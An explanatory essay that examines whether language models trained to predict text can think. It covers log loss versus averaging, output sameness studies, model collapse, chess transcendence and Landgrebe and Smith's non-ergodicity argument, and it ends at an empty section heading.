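# Can a statistical model of its training data think, and how could we tell?

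## What is the dispute, and how does a language model learn from data?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in a stretch of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Companies make them by fitting a network to an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The finished systems answer questions, write computer programs and work through mathematics problems, and researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to thinking. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe one camp that attributes the models' performance to human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, and another that attributes it to shallow pattern matching. The camps mostly agree about how the training works, so their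 dispute is about what it can produce.

### Tokens and predictions

Before a network can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. To explain language models to mathematicians, Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens: "I", "'ve", "never", "tick", "led", "an", "ech", "id", "na" and "!". The network receives "echidna" as three tokens, not seven letters. This matters when people judge a model by its mistakes. Many models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) attributes this error to tokens, because the letters don't reach the network directly, and treats the failure as closer to bad eyesight than to bad reasoning.

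In next-token prediction, the network takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token on its list. Given "I've never", for example, it might assign 0.6 to "been", 0.3 to "seen" and 0.1 to "tick". (The figures are invented, and a real list has many thousands of tokens.) These probabilities are the network's conditional distribution for that context. The distribution changes with the context, so after "I've never tickled an ech", the network should assign nearly all the probability to "id".

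What it takes to predict the next word well depends on the text. Williamson contrasts the opening of a 1909 book about algebra with a proof in a graduate geometry textbook. In the opening, a reader who has just been introduced to a monkey called Genius can only guess at the next word. In the proof, a reader who knows a little mathematics can tell that the missing token is the symbol for a point, and one who knows the geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is.

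One simple way to predict words is to count which ones tend to follow which. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, did roughly that in 1948 to approximate English. But counting soon fails because many phrases have never been recorded. When Williamson wrote his notes, a Google search found no page with the words "tickled an echidna", so a table of three-word sequences from the whole searchable web would have had no entry for them. A network that gives the phrase a sensible probability has to work it out from other material. Nobody in the dispute denies this, but they disagree about what kind of working out it is.

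### Weights, loss and pretraining

The adjustable settings are the weights, also known as parameters. They start out random, and the first predictions are close to uniform guesses. Training then runs real text through the network and checks, at every position, how much probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss adds up the penalties:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

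Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p$ is the probability the network gave it based on the tokens before it. In the invented example above, "tick" had a probability of 0.1, so it adds 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms). It would have added 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and nothing at a probability of 1. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss over a batch of texts, shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with another batch. Programmers don't enter rules of grammar or facts about echidnas, so if the network ends up with either, it came from these small shifts.

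Williamson reports how a small network trained on Shakespeare continued the prompt "To be or not" at different points in its training. After 200 steps, the output was close to random letters. After 1,000 steps, it read "To be or nothing are good men", and after 2,400, "To be or not to be some of you shall know".

The loss has a floor above zero. Plenty of things can follow "I've never", and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over them. The floor is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable it really is. Above it, the loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights and data, roughly as

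$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the amount of data, $L_\infty$ the floor, and the other letters constants that researchers fit to experiments. Williamson thinks this regularity explains much of the investment in AI, and adds that theorists have little idea where it comes from. The formula forecasts the loss. It has no term for reasoning, or for any other ability.

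### From base model to chatbot

This first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Williamson describes a base model as something like a slightly lossy compression of the internet, with output about as likely to contain insults, lies or gibberish as the internet is. A base model given the question "Have you ever tickled an echidna?" may well continue with a second question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

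Chat tuning trains the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the system produces attempts, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human preferences or an automatic check. For example, if the question is how many vowels "I've never tickled an echidna!" contains, a short program can check each attempt against the right answer, ten. There is a separate dispute over whether this stage takes a system beyond its training text. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that both kinds of further training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so neither is a filter on top of an unchanged base model.

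The model returns a probability for each possible token, and a separate rule picks one. Temperature controls that rule. At temperature $T$, the software raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$ the invented figures for "been", "seen" and "tick" become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At $T = 2$ they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Close to zero, the software picks "been" every time. The weights are the same at every temperature, so a run of predictable text is weak evidence about what the model has learned. Lin attributes much of the familiar "assistant voice" to low temperatures and long, cautious instructions from the developer.

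### The two claims

One claim is that fitting a network to a mass of text blends the text together, and that the blend lacks the structure thinking needs. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made an earlier, related claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the social harms of ever larger models. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They described it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that text is only the form of language, and that a network trained only on text has never shared a thought with a listener. They said its output seems coherent because human readers can't help reading intentions into fluent sentences.

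The phrase "stochastic parrots" has since come to mean something different from this argument. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) identifies a "strong" version, which holds that everything a model does can ultimately be explained by statistics of which tokens occur together, surface patterns of syntax and similar features. This version is a claim about what happens inside the network, whereas Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued mainly from the text the network was trained on.

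The best-known image for the blending claim comes from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It starts with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. The machine's copy of a floor plan legibly labelled all three rooms as 14.13 square metres, though two of them had other areas. To save space, the photocopier had stored a single copy of image regions that looked alike, and it reused that copy for every label. Chiang proposed that a language model compresses the web in a similarly lossy way, as a JPEG file compresses a photograph, and that its confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, are the equivalent of the wrong room sizes. Image software often fills in a lost pixel with the average of its neighbours, and in Chiang's account ChatGPT does something similar with paragraphs. When asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in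 the style of the Declaration of Independence, it produces the text that lies between the two.

The essay is more careful than its title, because Chiang grants that compression and understanding are connected. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could also do sums that were never in the file. Chiang objected that GPT-3, the model behind the original ChatGPT, hadn't worked out those rules. It got almost all two-digit sums right but only ten per cent of five-digit ones, and its errors suggested that it failed to carry the 1, although the web is full of explanations of carrying. This is evidence that GPT-3 compressed its data without finding the rule for addition, but it doesn't settle whether a better compression would find it.

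Chiang relies more on the word "average" in his later essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024). He reasons that a ten-thousand-word short story takes something like ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt supplies perhaps a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. It can "take an average of the choices that other writers have made", which he equates with the least interesting choices possible, or it can mimic a particular writer. The sentence about averaging therefore concerns fiction, and describes one of two ways to produce a dull story. Treating it as a general account of how language models work goes well beyond what Chiang argued. Lin sees the same thing happen to "blurry JPEG" and "stochastic parrots", which both began as arguments of limited scope and became folk theories of what the technology is.

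The opposing claim is that predicting text well enough may require a model of whatever produced the text. This argument is associated with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Williamson makes it with little hedging, writing that a very good next-token predictor "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

Williamson and Chiang use almost the same picture of lossy compression but come to opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much of the structure behind the text survives.

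### Cognition, intelligence and consciousness

"Can it think?" combines at least three questions. The first is whether a system performs cognitive operations, such as drawing an inference, keeping track of a changing situation or carrying the 1 when adding. The second is whether it is generally intelligent, meaning that it can handle a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. The third is whether it is conscious, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase.

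A system could do well on the first question and badly on the second. Chiang's 2024 essay gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human and played forty-four million games in training. He compares it with laboratory rats that learned to steer small vehicles towards food in twenty-four practice sessions. The computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills, and by that standard the rats are more intelligent. Even someone who doubts the standard can accept that excelling at one task is different from being intelligent in general.

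Whether a model is conscious is a separate question from whether it thinks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that abilities such as finding one's way in space or working out what others believe can in principle exist without any experience. The evidence for consciousness and for thinking also differs. Grzankowski and colleagues show that pointing to a model's training explains away a mental capacity only if the training explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Training can explain reports of feelings in this way, because a network that has learned from countless human descriptions of feelings will produce more of them whether or not it feels anything. The same argument doesn't work against reasoning. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task, so "it only predicts the next token" and "it does arithmetic" can both be true. This doesn't show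 that any model reasons, but it means that a description of the training objective can't settle whether one does.

Chiang's 2024 essay moves between all three questions. He writes that ChatGPT "feels nothing and desires nothing" and therefore isn't really using language. Later he doubts whether current programs deserve to be called intelligent at all. A reader who accepts the first point still doesn't know whether the system can carry the 1 when adding. The dispute over what statistical training can produce concerns only cognition and general intelligence.

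### Three strengths of "cannot"

Critics who write that language models cannot think may mean that no system fitted to past data ever could. They may mean that a particular training method, usually pretraining on text, won't produce a model that thinks, however far developers take the method. Or they may mean only that current models don't think yet. Each claim would need different evidence to support or refute it.

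Failures of particular models support "not yet", and this evidence goes out of date as the models do. Chiang's argument from GPT-3's failures at arithmetic relies on such evidence. He said he would give up his analogy if models produced output good enough to train new models, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough. Williamson acknowledges that forecasts in this area have aged badly, including his own. By 2026 most mathematicians had asked a language model a question and got a useful answer, which he and many others had predicted, as recently as two years earlier, would not happen.

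The parrot charge of 2021 is about how language models are trained. Bender, Gebru and colleagues thought the training data lacked something, so a bigger network trained on more of the same text wouldn't answer the charge unless the text turned out to contain what they thought was missing. Not every success counts against the charge either. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to online genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That is a striking result for the combined system, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what pretraining achieves alone. The same caution applies to *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), which holds that the parrot metaphor has reached its limits because reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gain information from their own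 output. If so, "parrot" is a poor name for those systems, but a critic of pretraining could agree and credit the later stages of training.

The claim "cannot in principle" is much harder to defend. No number of failures can establish it, because one clear success by a later system would refute it. It needs an argument that covers every possible system fitted to past data, and Chiang doesn't offer one about intelligence. He writes that it is "not impossible" that programs will one day do anything a human being can do, though he didn't expect it within a few years. When he writes "never" at the end of the 2024 essay, he is talking about the meaning people bring into the world by living among others. The remark about averaging, however, describes what a model does with its training text. If it holds for language models generally, it would give critics of the method a strong case, and the way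 to check it is to examine the mathematics of the loss.

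## Does training average the data together?

In training, gradient descent lowers the average loss over a batch of texts, so each example has a small influence on the result. Whether the network's predictions are also averages of the examples depends on what the network outputs and how the loss scores it. A data set with only two values is enough to show the difference.

### Squared error and log loss

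Suppose the data are the numbers −1 and +1 in equal shares, with no clue to which comes next. A learner has to name a single number $c$, and its penalty is the squared distance from the right answer. Its average loss is

$$\tfrac12(c-1)^2+\tfrac12(c+1)^2=c^2+1$$

which is smallest at $c=0$. Always guessing +1 costs 2 on average and guessing 0 costs 1, so the best prediction is a number that never occurs in the data. The same happens with any data. The average squared error equals the variance of the data plus the squared distance between $c$ and the mean, and the learner can only shrink the second part. If it also has some context to go on, its best guess is the conditional mean, which is the mean of the cases that share that context. This is a real blend, like the averaged pixel in Chiang's comparison.

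A language model spreads probability over the possible answers instead. If it gives $p$ to +1 and $1-p$ to −1, the average log loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0.69. A lopsided prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 costs 1.20. A model that put all its probability on 0 would have an infinite loss, because it gave nothing to either of the values that occur. So the best answer under squared error is the worst possible one under log loss.

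For any number of possible tokens, write $q$ for the real distribution of what comes next in some context and $p$ for the model's prediction. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)=H(q)+D(q\,\|\,p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the true distribution, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The best prediction is therefore the whole conditional distribution. A continuation that follows a context one time in a thousand should get a probability of 0.001, and a model that rounds this down to zero has a higher loss. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes pretraining as learning a distribution that matches the text.

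The averaging depends as much on the form of the output as on the penalty, because the learner has to give one number where the data contain two. If it had to report a probability for each value instead, squared error on those probabilities would also be lowest when it gave each value a probability of one half.

This argument applies to the best possible predictor, which a real network with limited weights and data only approaches. It also assumes that past data are a fair guide to future data. Some critics dispute that assumption by pointing to non-ergodic processes, in which the average over one long history can differ from the average over many. Their objection is separate from the claim that training blends the data together.

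### Averages inside the network

One version of the charge is based on how the model works rather than on the loss used to train it. Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel "average"*, a blog post written in defence of Chiang, focuses on how a language model combines the words of a prompt. Each word corresponds to a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a mathematical space, and the model adds the vectors up, giving more weight to the important ones. The post argues that a weighted sum of vectors is equivalent to an average, so language models are "averaging machines".

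Modern networks do average vectors, in an operation called attention, which brings information from earlier words to bear on the current one. But averaging doesn't have to lose the information in the vectors. If two values are coded as the single numbers −1 and +1, their average is 0, which many other sets of numbers also have as their average. If they are coded as the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (½, ½), which still records that there were two values in equal shares. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) works out the assumptions under which attention computes the best estimate, as measured by squared error, but shows that this alone doesn't establish good next-token prediction. That depends on whether the averaged vector keeps the information that matters for the next token, and on whether the last part of the network uses it correctly.

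So an average in the middle of the calculation is weak evidence that the output is a blend. More importantly, the blog post concedes that "Heian" should count for more than "the" in a question about Japan's capital in the Heian period. If the context sets the weights, the result can be far from an average of the data.

### Two authors

Suppose the training text comes in equal shares from two authors, Ann and Ben. Where "while" or "whilst" would fit, Ann writes "whilst" 90 per cent of the time and Ben 10 per cent. A predictor that has no context should give "whilst" a probability of

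$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$$

This is an average over the authors, and it describes neither of them.

Now let the predictor see three earlier words, each of which Ann would have chosen with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.1 (say "amongst", "learnt" and "towards"), and assume that each author makes these choices independently. Bayes' rule gives the weight on Ann:

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3+0.1^3}=\frac{0.729}{0.730}\approx0.999$$

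The prediction for "whilst" is then 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.90, which is practically Ann's own rate.

| Words seen that suggest Ann | Weight on Ann | Probability of "whilst" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The arithmetic is the same throughout: take each author's prediction, multiply by the author's weight, and add. Statisticians call it Bayesian model averaging, so the word "average" is accurate. Yet after three words the average has almost nothing of Ben in it. (The weights are a small example of a belief state, a predictor's probabilities over the hidden states the source may be in.)

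When such a predictor writes a text from scratch at temperature 1, the probabilities are exactly the same as if someone had tossed a coin to pick an author and then let that author write the whole text. Suppose the choice comes up ten times. The first time, each option has a 50 per cent chance. If the predictor writes "whilst", that word becomes part of the context, the weight on Ann rises to 0.9, and the later choices mostly follow her usage. A text with five of each, which would be a halfway style, turns up about 0.15 per cent of the time. A predictor that ignored its context and stayed at 50 per cent would produce one about 25 per cent of the time.

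Real documents have many kinds of hidden sources besides their authors. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, give the example of friends who meet in a bar and order a …, where "beer" or "cocktail" should be likely. A predictor that used only the last few words would miss the mention of the bar and might continue with "three course menu". In their mathematical model, each document has a hidden context, which the network has to estimate from the document so far. Their proof shows that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can approximate a standard statistical method that takes a weighted average of earlier cases, with the most weight on those most like the present one. The result is again a set of probabilities for the next word. The model shows how a predictor can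 average over cases and still distinguish between contexts, though Kong and colleagues don't offer it as a realistic picture of text.

So pretraining doesn't push a model towards a single blended answer. A model with little context does mix its sources, and a network that weighted them badly would also mix them when it shouldn't. We need experiments to find out how well real networks weight their sources.

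### Why the answers still sound alike

Low temperatures partly explain why people complain that chatbots write clichéd poems. If a model gives "time is a river" a slightly higher probability than "time is a weaver", it produces "river" every time at a temperature near zero. In the example with −1 and +1, a low temperature gives one of those two numbers over and over, and never gives 0. In both cases the model returns the mode, which is the most common answer people gave, and in poetry that answer is often a cliché.

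Preference training has a similar effect, and it changes the weights. It rewards the model for responses that people prefer, but holds it close to where it started. A number usually written β sets the strength of that restraint. Say 60 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, and the model starts out giving them equal probability. Under the standard formula, the ratio of their probabilities after training is

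$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, response A gets 60 per cent, the same as its support among the raters. At β = 0.1 it gets 98 per cent. (The figures are invented.) *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind, that the majority's favourite ends up far more probable than its share of the population's preferences. The paper attributes this to the restraint term, whereas *Diverse Preference Optimization* attributes the loss of diversity to the pursuit of reward and finds that a weaker restraint leaves less diversity. In the formula above, the exponent 1/β reflects both the restraint and the pursuit of reward. It works much as 1/T does for temperature, except that it acts on whole responses.

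Human raters may also make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues reporting that people tend to prefer responses that were already likely under a base model, even when the responses are equally correct. In the paper's own experiments, however, further training on examples left some models less varied than the text they were meant to imitate and others more varied, depending on the model and the data.

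*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) made the sameness of models' responses famous. The researchers chose 100 requests from about 26,000 open-ended ones that people had sent to a chatbot, and collected 50 responses to each from each of more than 70 models. They sampled at temperature 1, but only from the most likely tokens that together covered 90 per cent of the probability. They used another model to turn each response into a vector, then measured how closely the vectors pointed the same way, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers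 formed one big cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with different requests suggests.

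The finding of two clusters held up less well. In a fresh set of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, alongside pickpockets, glaciers, candles and many rarer images. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The responses are still very concentrated, as Schaeffer and colleagues accept, but they have one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones that a better prompt could bring out. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery made the responses more spread out and reduced the most popular idea's share, but didn't clearly raise the number of different ideas.

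The argument most needs human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly might be reproducing human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but gave up on them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. The models' answers resembled one another far more than the people's did, even after controls for how the responses were structured. I would put more weight on this result than on any similarity score without a human baseline, though it concerns creativity tests and not chatbot use in general.

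To find where in training the sameness comes from, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, through the stages after pretraining. Answers were already very similar after chat tuning, before any preference training, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. The researchers also tested base models. When they gave a base model the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the continuations varied widely, and one compared time to a rubber band. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, 87 per cent of Llama 3.1's answers compared time to a river, and 85 per cent of OLMo 3's compared it to a thief.

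This is the two-author example in a real network. The words "Happy to help" make the network give more weight to a certain kind of writer, one who uses the obvious metaphor. The plain prompt still produces the wide distribution.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach the model new metaphors. When they added a single example that began "Time is a sandwich" to the chat-tuning data, the tuned model still chose the river 48 per cent of the time and never used the sandwich. It took five to seven copies for the model to adopt the sandwich. They conclude that chat tuning reveals and amplifies preferences the model acquired in pretraining. Their evidence comes from metaphors on five topics and mostly from small models, and a preliminary check found that frequency in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict which metaphor a model prefers.

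Other findings point to the later stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which chat tuning preserved diversity but preference training reduced it, until 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test drew answers with only one meaning. But TruthfulQA asks factual questions, where agreement on one answer may be good. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data, enough repetition for the model to pick up almost any subject.

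### Training on a model's own output

A narrow distribution does more damage when the next model trains on its output. Chiang had set such training as the test of his analogy, and in 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported a discouraging result in the *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to Fortier and colleagues' summary of this line of work, models trained this way progressively lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution and drift towards uniform output.

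Even a perfect model would have this problem. Suppose a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, and the model generates a thousand examples to train its successor. The chance that the phrase appears in none of them is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, a successor that fits those examples exactly gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Common phrases hardly ever vanish this way, so the losses are mostly of rare phrases, and they accumulate over generations. Sampling at a low temperature speeds up the process by making rare phrases even less likely.

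In each round of model collapse, the log loss still trains the model to match its data, but the data, sampled from the previous model, become less varied. Model collapse is therefore evidence about training models on their own samples, and gives little evidence about the effect of one round of training on human text.

This loss also depends on throwing the earlier data away. If every generation trains on the original human text plus the new output, the rare phrase's share can't fall to zero, because the original text still contains it. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), whose title proposes "accumulating real and synthetic data" as the way to break the cycle.

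### When averaging beats the people averaged

Concentrating on the most common answer can also make a model better than anyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels.

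At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 (elsewhere the paper puts the first nearer 1450). Their training data contained no rating or reward for any move, and no games by players that strong.

The temperature had to be low for a mathematical reason. If every player is equally likely to have produced any given position, minimising the log loss leads the model to the plain average of the players' move probabilities. At temperature 1, a model that samples from this average scores, on average, exactly what the players score on average, so it can't beat the best of them. At a lower temperature, the model plays the moves with the highest average probability more often. If 40 per cent of weak players find the right move in some position and the other 60 per cent split evenly among six blunders, the right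 move is still the most common choice, even though most players miss it. A model at a temperature near zero will therefore almost always play it.

The games fit this account. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move on average, and by much more in a few positions, presumably those where a single player is liable to blunder.

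The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were too uniform, and in positions common enough to compare, the players' choices did vary less as the rating cap went up. They argue that random mistakes may explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. With only three models, the evidence for this explanation is limited.

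Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They made up a set of linked facts about fictional people and places, then gave each simulated expert right answers about some of the facts and random wrong answers about the rest. With 100 experts who each got only 20 per cent of the facts right, a small language model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent correctly at temperature zero. The wrong answers cancelled out because the experts tended to make different mistakes. At temperature 1, the model stayed close to the experts' level.

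People often do make the same mistake, and then a vote makes things worse. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of $N$ attempts is worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes. A million would count as about 3.3, so extra voters eventually add almost nothing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 language models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent.

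A model can avoid repeating a popular misconception if the context points it to the people who know better. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew a small part of the facts and wrote mostly about that part. The trained model could do better than any of them, because most of the text on each subject came from experts who had it right. This is the same weighting as in the example of Ann and Ben, with knowledge in place of style. The weighting stops helping when the people who are wrong about a subject write about it as much as the people who are right.

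Voting and selection both return answers that some source already had. Zhang and colleagues say that their chess result is not evidence of new abstract reasoning, or of solutions that a human expert couldn't have found. To show either, a model would have to combine pieces of knowledge that no single source had in full. Abreu and colleagues describe a simple case in which a question requires two linked facts, and one expert knows the first while another knows the second. Nobody in the training data could have answered the question, so there is no majority to follow. They argue that a model may still answer correctly if it tends to learn simple rules and a rule for combining facts is simpler than a list of all the combinations.

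## Is it mathematically impossible for a model fitted to past data to be intelligent?

A model that answers a question by combining facts from different experts relies on a rule that held in its training data and still holds for the new question. Some critics argue that the world people live in is too changeable for a computer to learn such rules from past data. If they are right, better training won't help, and the strongest claim against statistical models, that they cannot in principle be intelligent, is true. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend that claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They think machines cannot match even the intelligence of a crow.

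### The argument from complex systems

The book is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Landgrebe and Smith define as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well with the problems people face. They claim that the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. They argue that nobody can build such a model of any complex system, including the brain, so nobody can build an AGI.

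Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A machine with millions of parts may be merely complicated if equations can still describe what it does. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. Such systems gain and lose parts, their parts interact differently depending on what they are, and all four fundamental forces of physics typically play a role. A supply of energy keeps the systems from settling down, their boundaries with their surroundings shift, and tiny initial differences can grow large. They are also non-ergodic. Simon gives the weather and the stock market as examples.

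Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one can use mathematics to turn the laws of physics into a usable model of a brain. They accept that the brain obeys those laws, and they don't blame slow computers. They compare an AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and by "impossible" they mainly mean impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". One of their examples is the halting problem, which is that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

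### The wealth gamble

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) rests the argument mainly on non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one long history has the same average as many histories side by side. One person who rolls a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, and what an observer sees along one history can depend on how that history began.

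Their example is a gamble described by Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average multiplier is

$$\tfrac12\times1.5+\tfrac12\times0.6=1.05$$

so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once ends up with £90, whichever comes first. The typical growth per round is the geometric mean,

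$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead, and a few enormous fortunes pull up the average.

Training lowers a model's average loss on past examples. The standard guarantee that the loss will also be low on new examples assumes that both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it operates in are non-ergodic, so new data will always come from a different distribution, and a low training loss therefore can't guarantee a low loss on new examples.

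### Non-ergodic processes that a model can learn

The gamble doesn't support that last step, because its rule never changes. A learner that sees enough rounds will find that half of them multiply wealth by 1.5 and half by 0.6, and its prediction will be as good in the millionth round as in the first. The rule works for any amount of wealth, so it still holds when the players' wealth drifts outside the range in the training data. The learner can also calculate that a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

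Ann and Ben's texts also come from a non-ergodic process if we imagine that each text goes on for ever, because the rate of "whilst" is 90 or 10 per cent in any one text and 50 per cent over all of them. Yet nothing changes between training and use, so a predictor can still do well. (Researchers have also trained a network on a non-ergodic process involving walkers on a grid.)

Non-ergodicity and distribution shift can each occur without the other. For example, rolls of a fair die and rolls of a loaded die are both ergodic processes, but a model trained on one and tested on the other faces a distribution shift.

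Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack regular, recurring patterns. But then a model would fail because those patterns are missing, and the difference between the two averages only illustrates that averages can mislead. To show that no fitted model can cope with human life, they would need separate evidence that human life has too few stable patterns to learn from.

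### When the guarantee is missing

Human life changes, so a model will be used in situations unlike those in its training data. The usual guarantee then no longer applies, but the model can still succeed, depending on what has changed.

Sometimes the inputs are new but the rule is the same, as when a model trained mostly on short sums is given a long one. GPT-3's poor results on five-digit sums show that a model can fail on such inputs, but a model that had learned the rule for carrying would have passed the test.

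In other cases the rule itself changes. If a country switches to driving on the other side of the road, a model trained only on the old rule will be wrong, and so will a driver who hasn't heard about the change. Both need new information, and a language model can get some of it from the text in its input.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, wrote that a language model performs worse and starts to hallucinate when its training data contain too little that resembles the input. In 2026 they went further and predicted that machines won't be able to handle token sequences missing from their training material. Experiments can check both claims, but neither follows from the lack of a guarantee. In the 2026 paper they also argue that contaminated and faulty benchmarks overstate what models can do, though they accept that this doesn't prove AGI impossible.

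### Two replies from mathematics and physics

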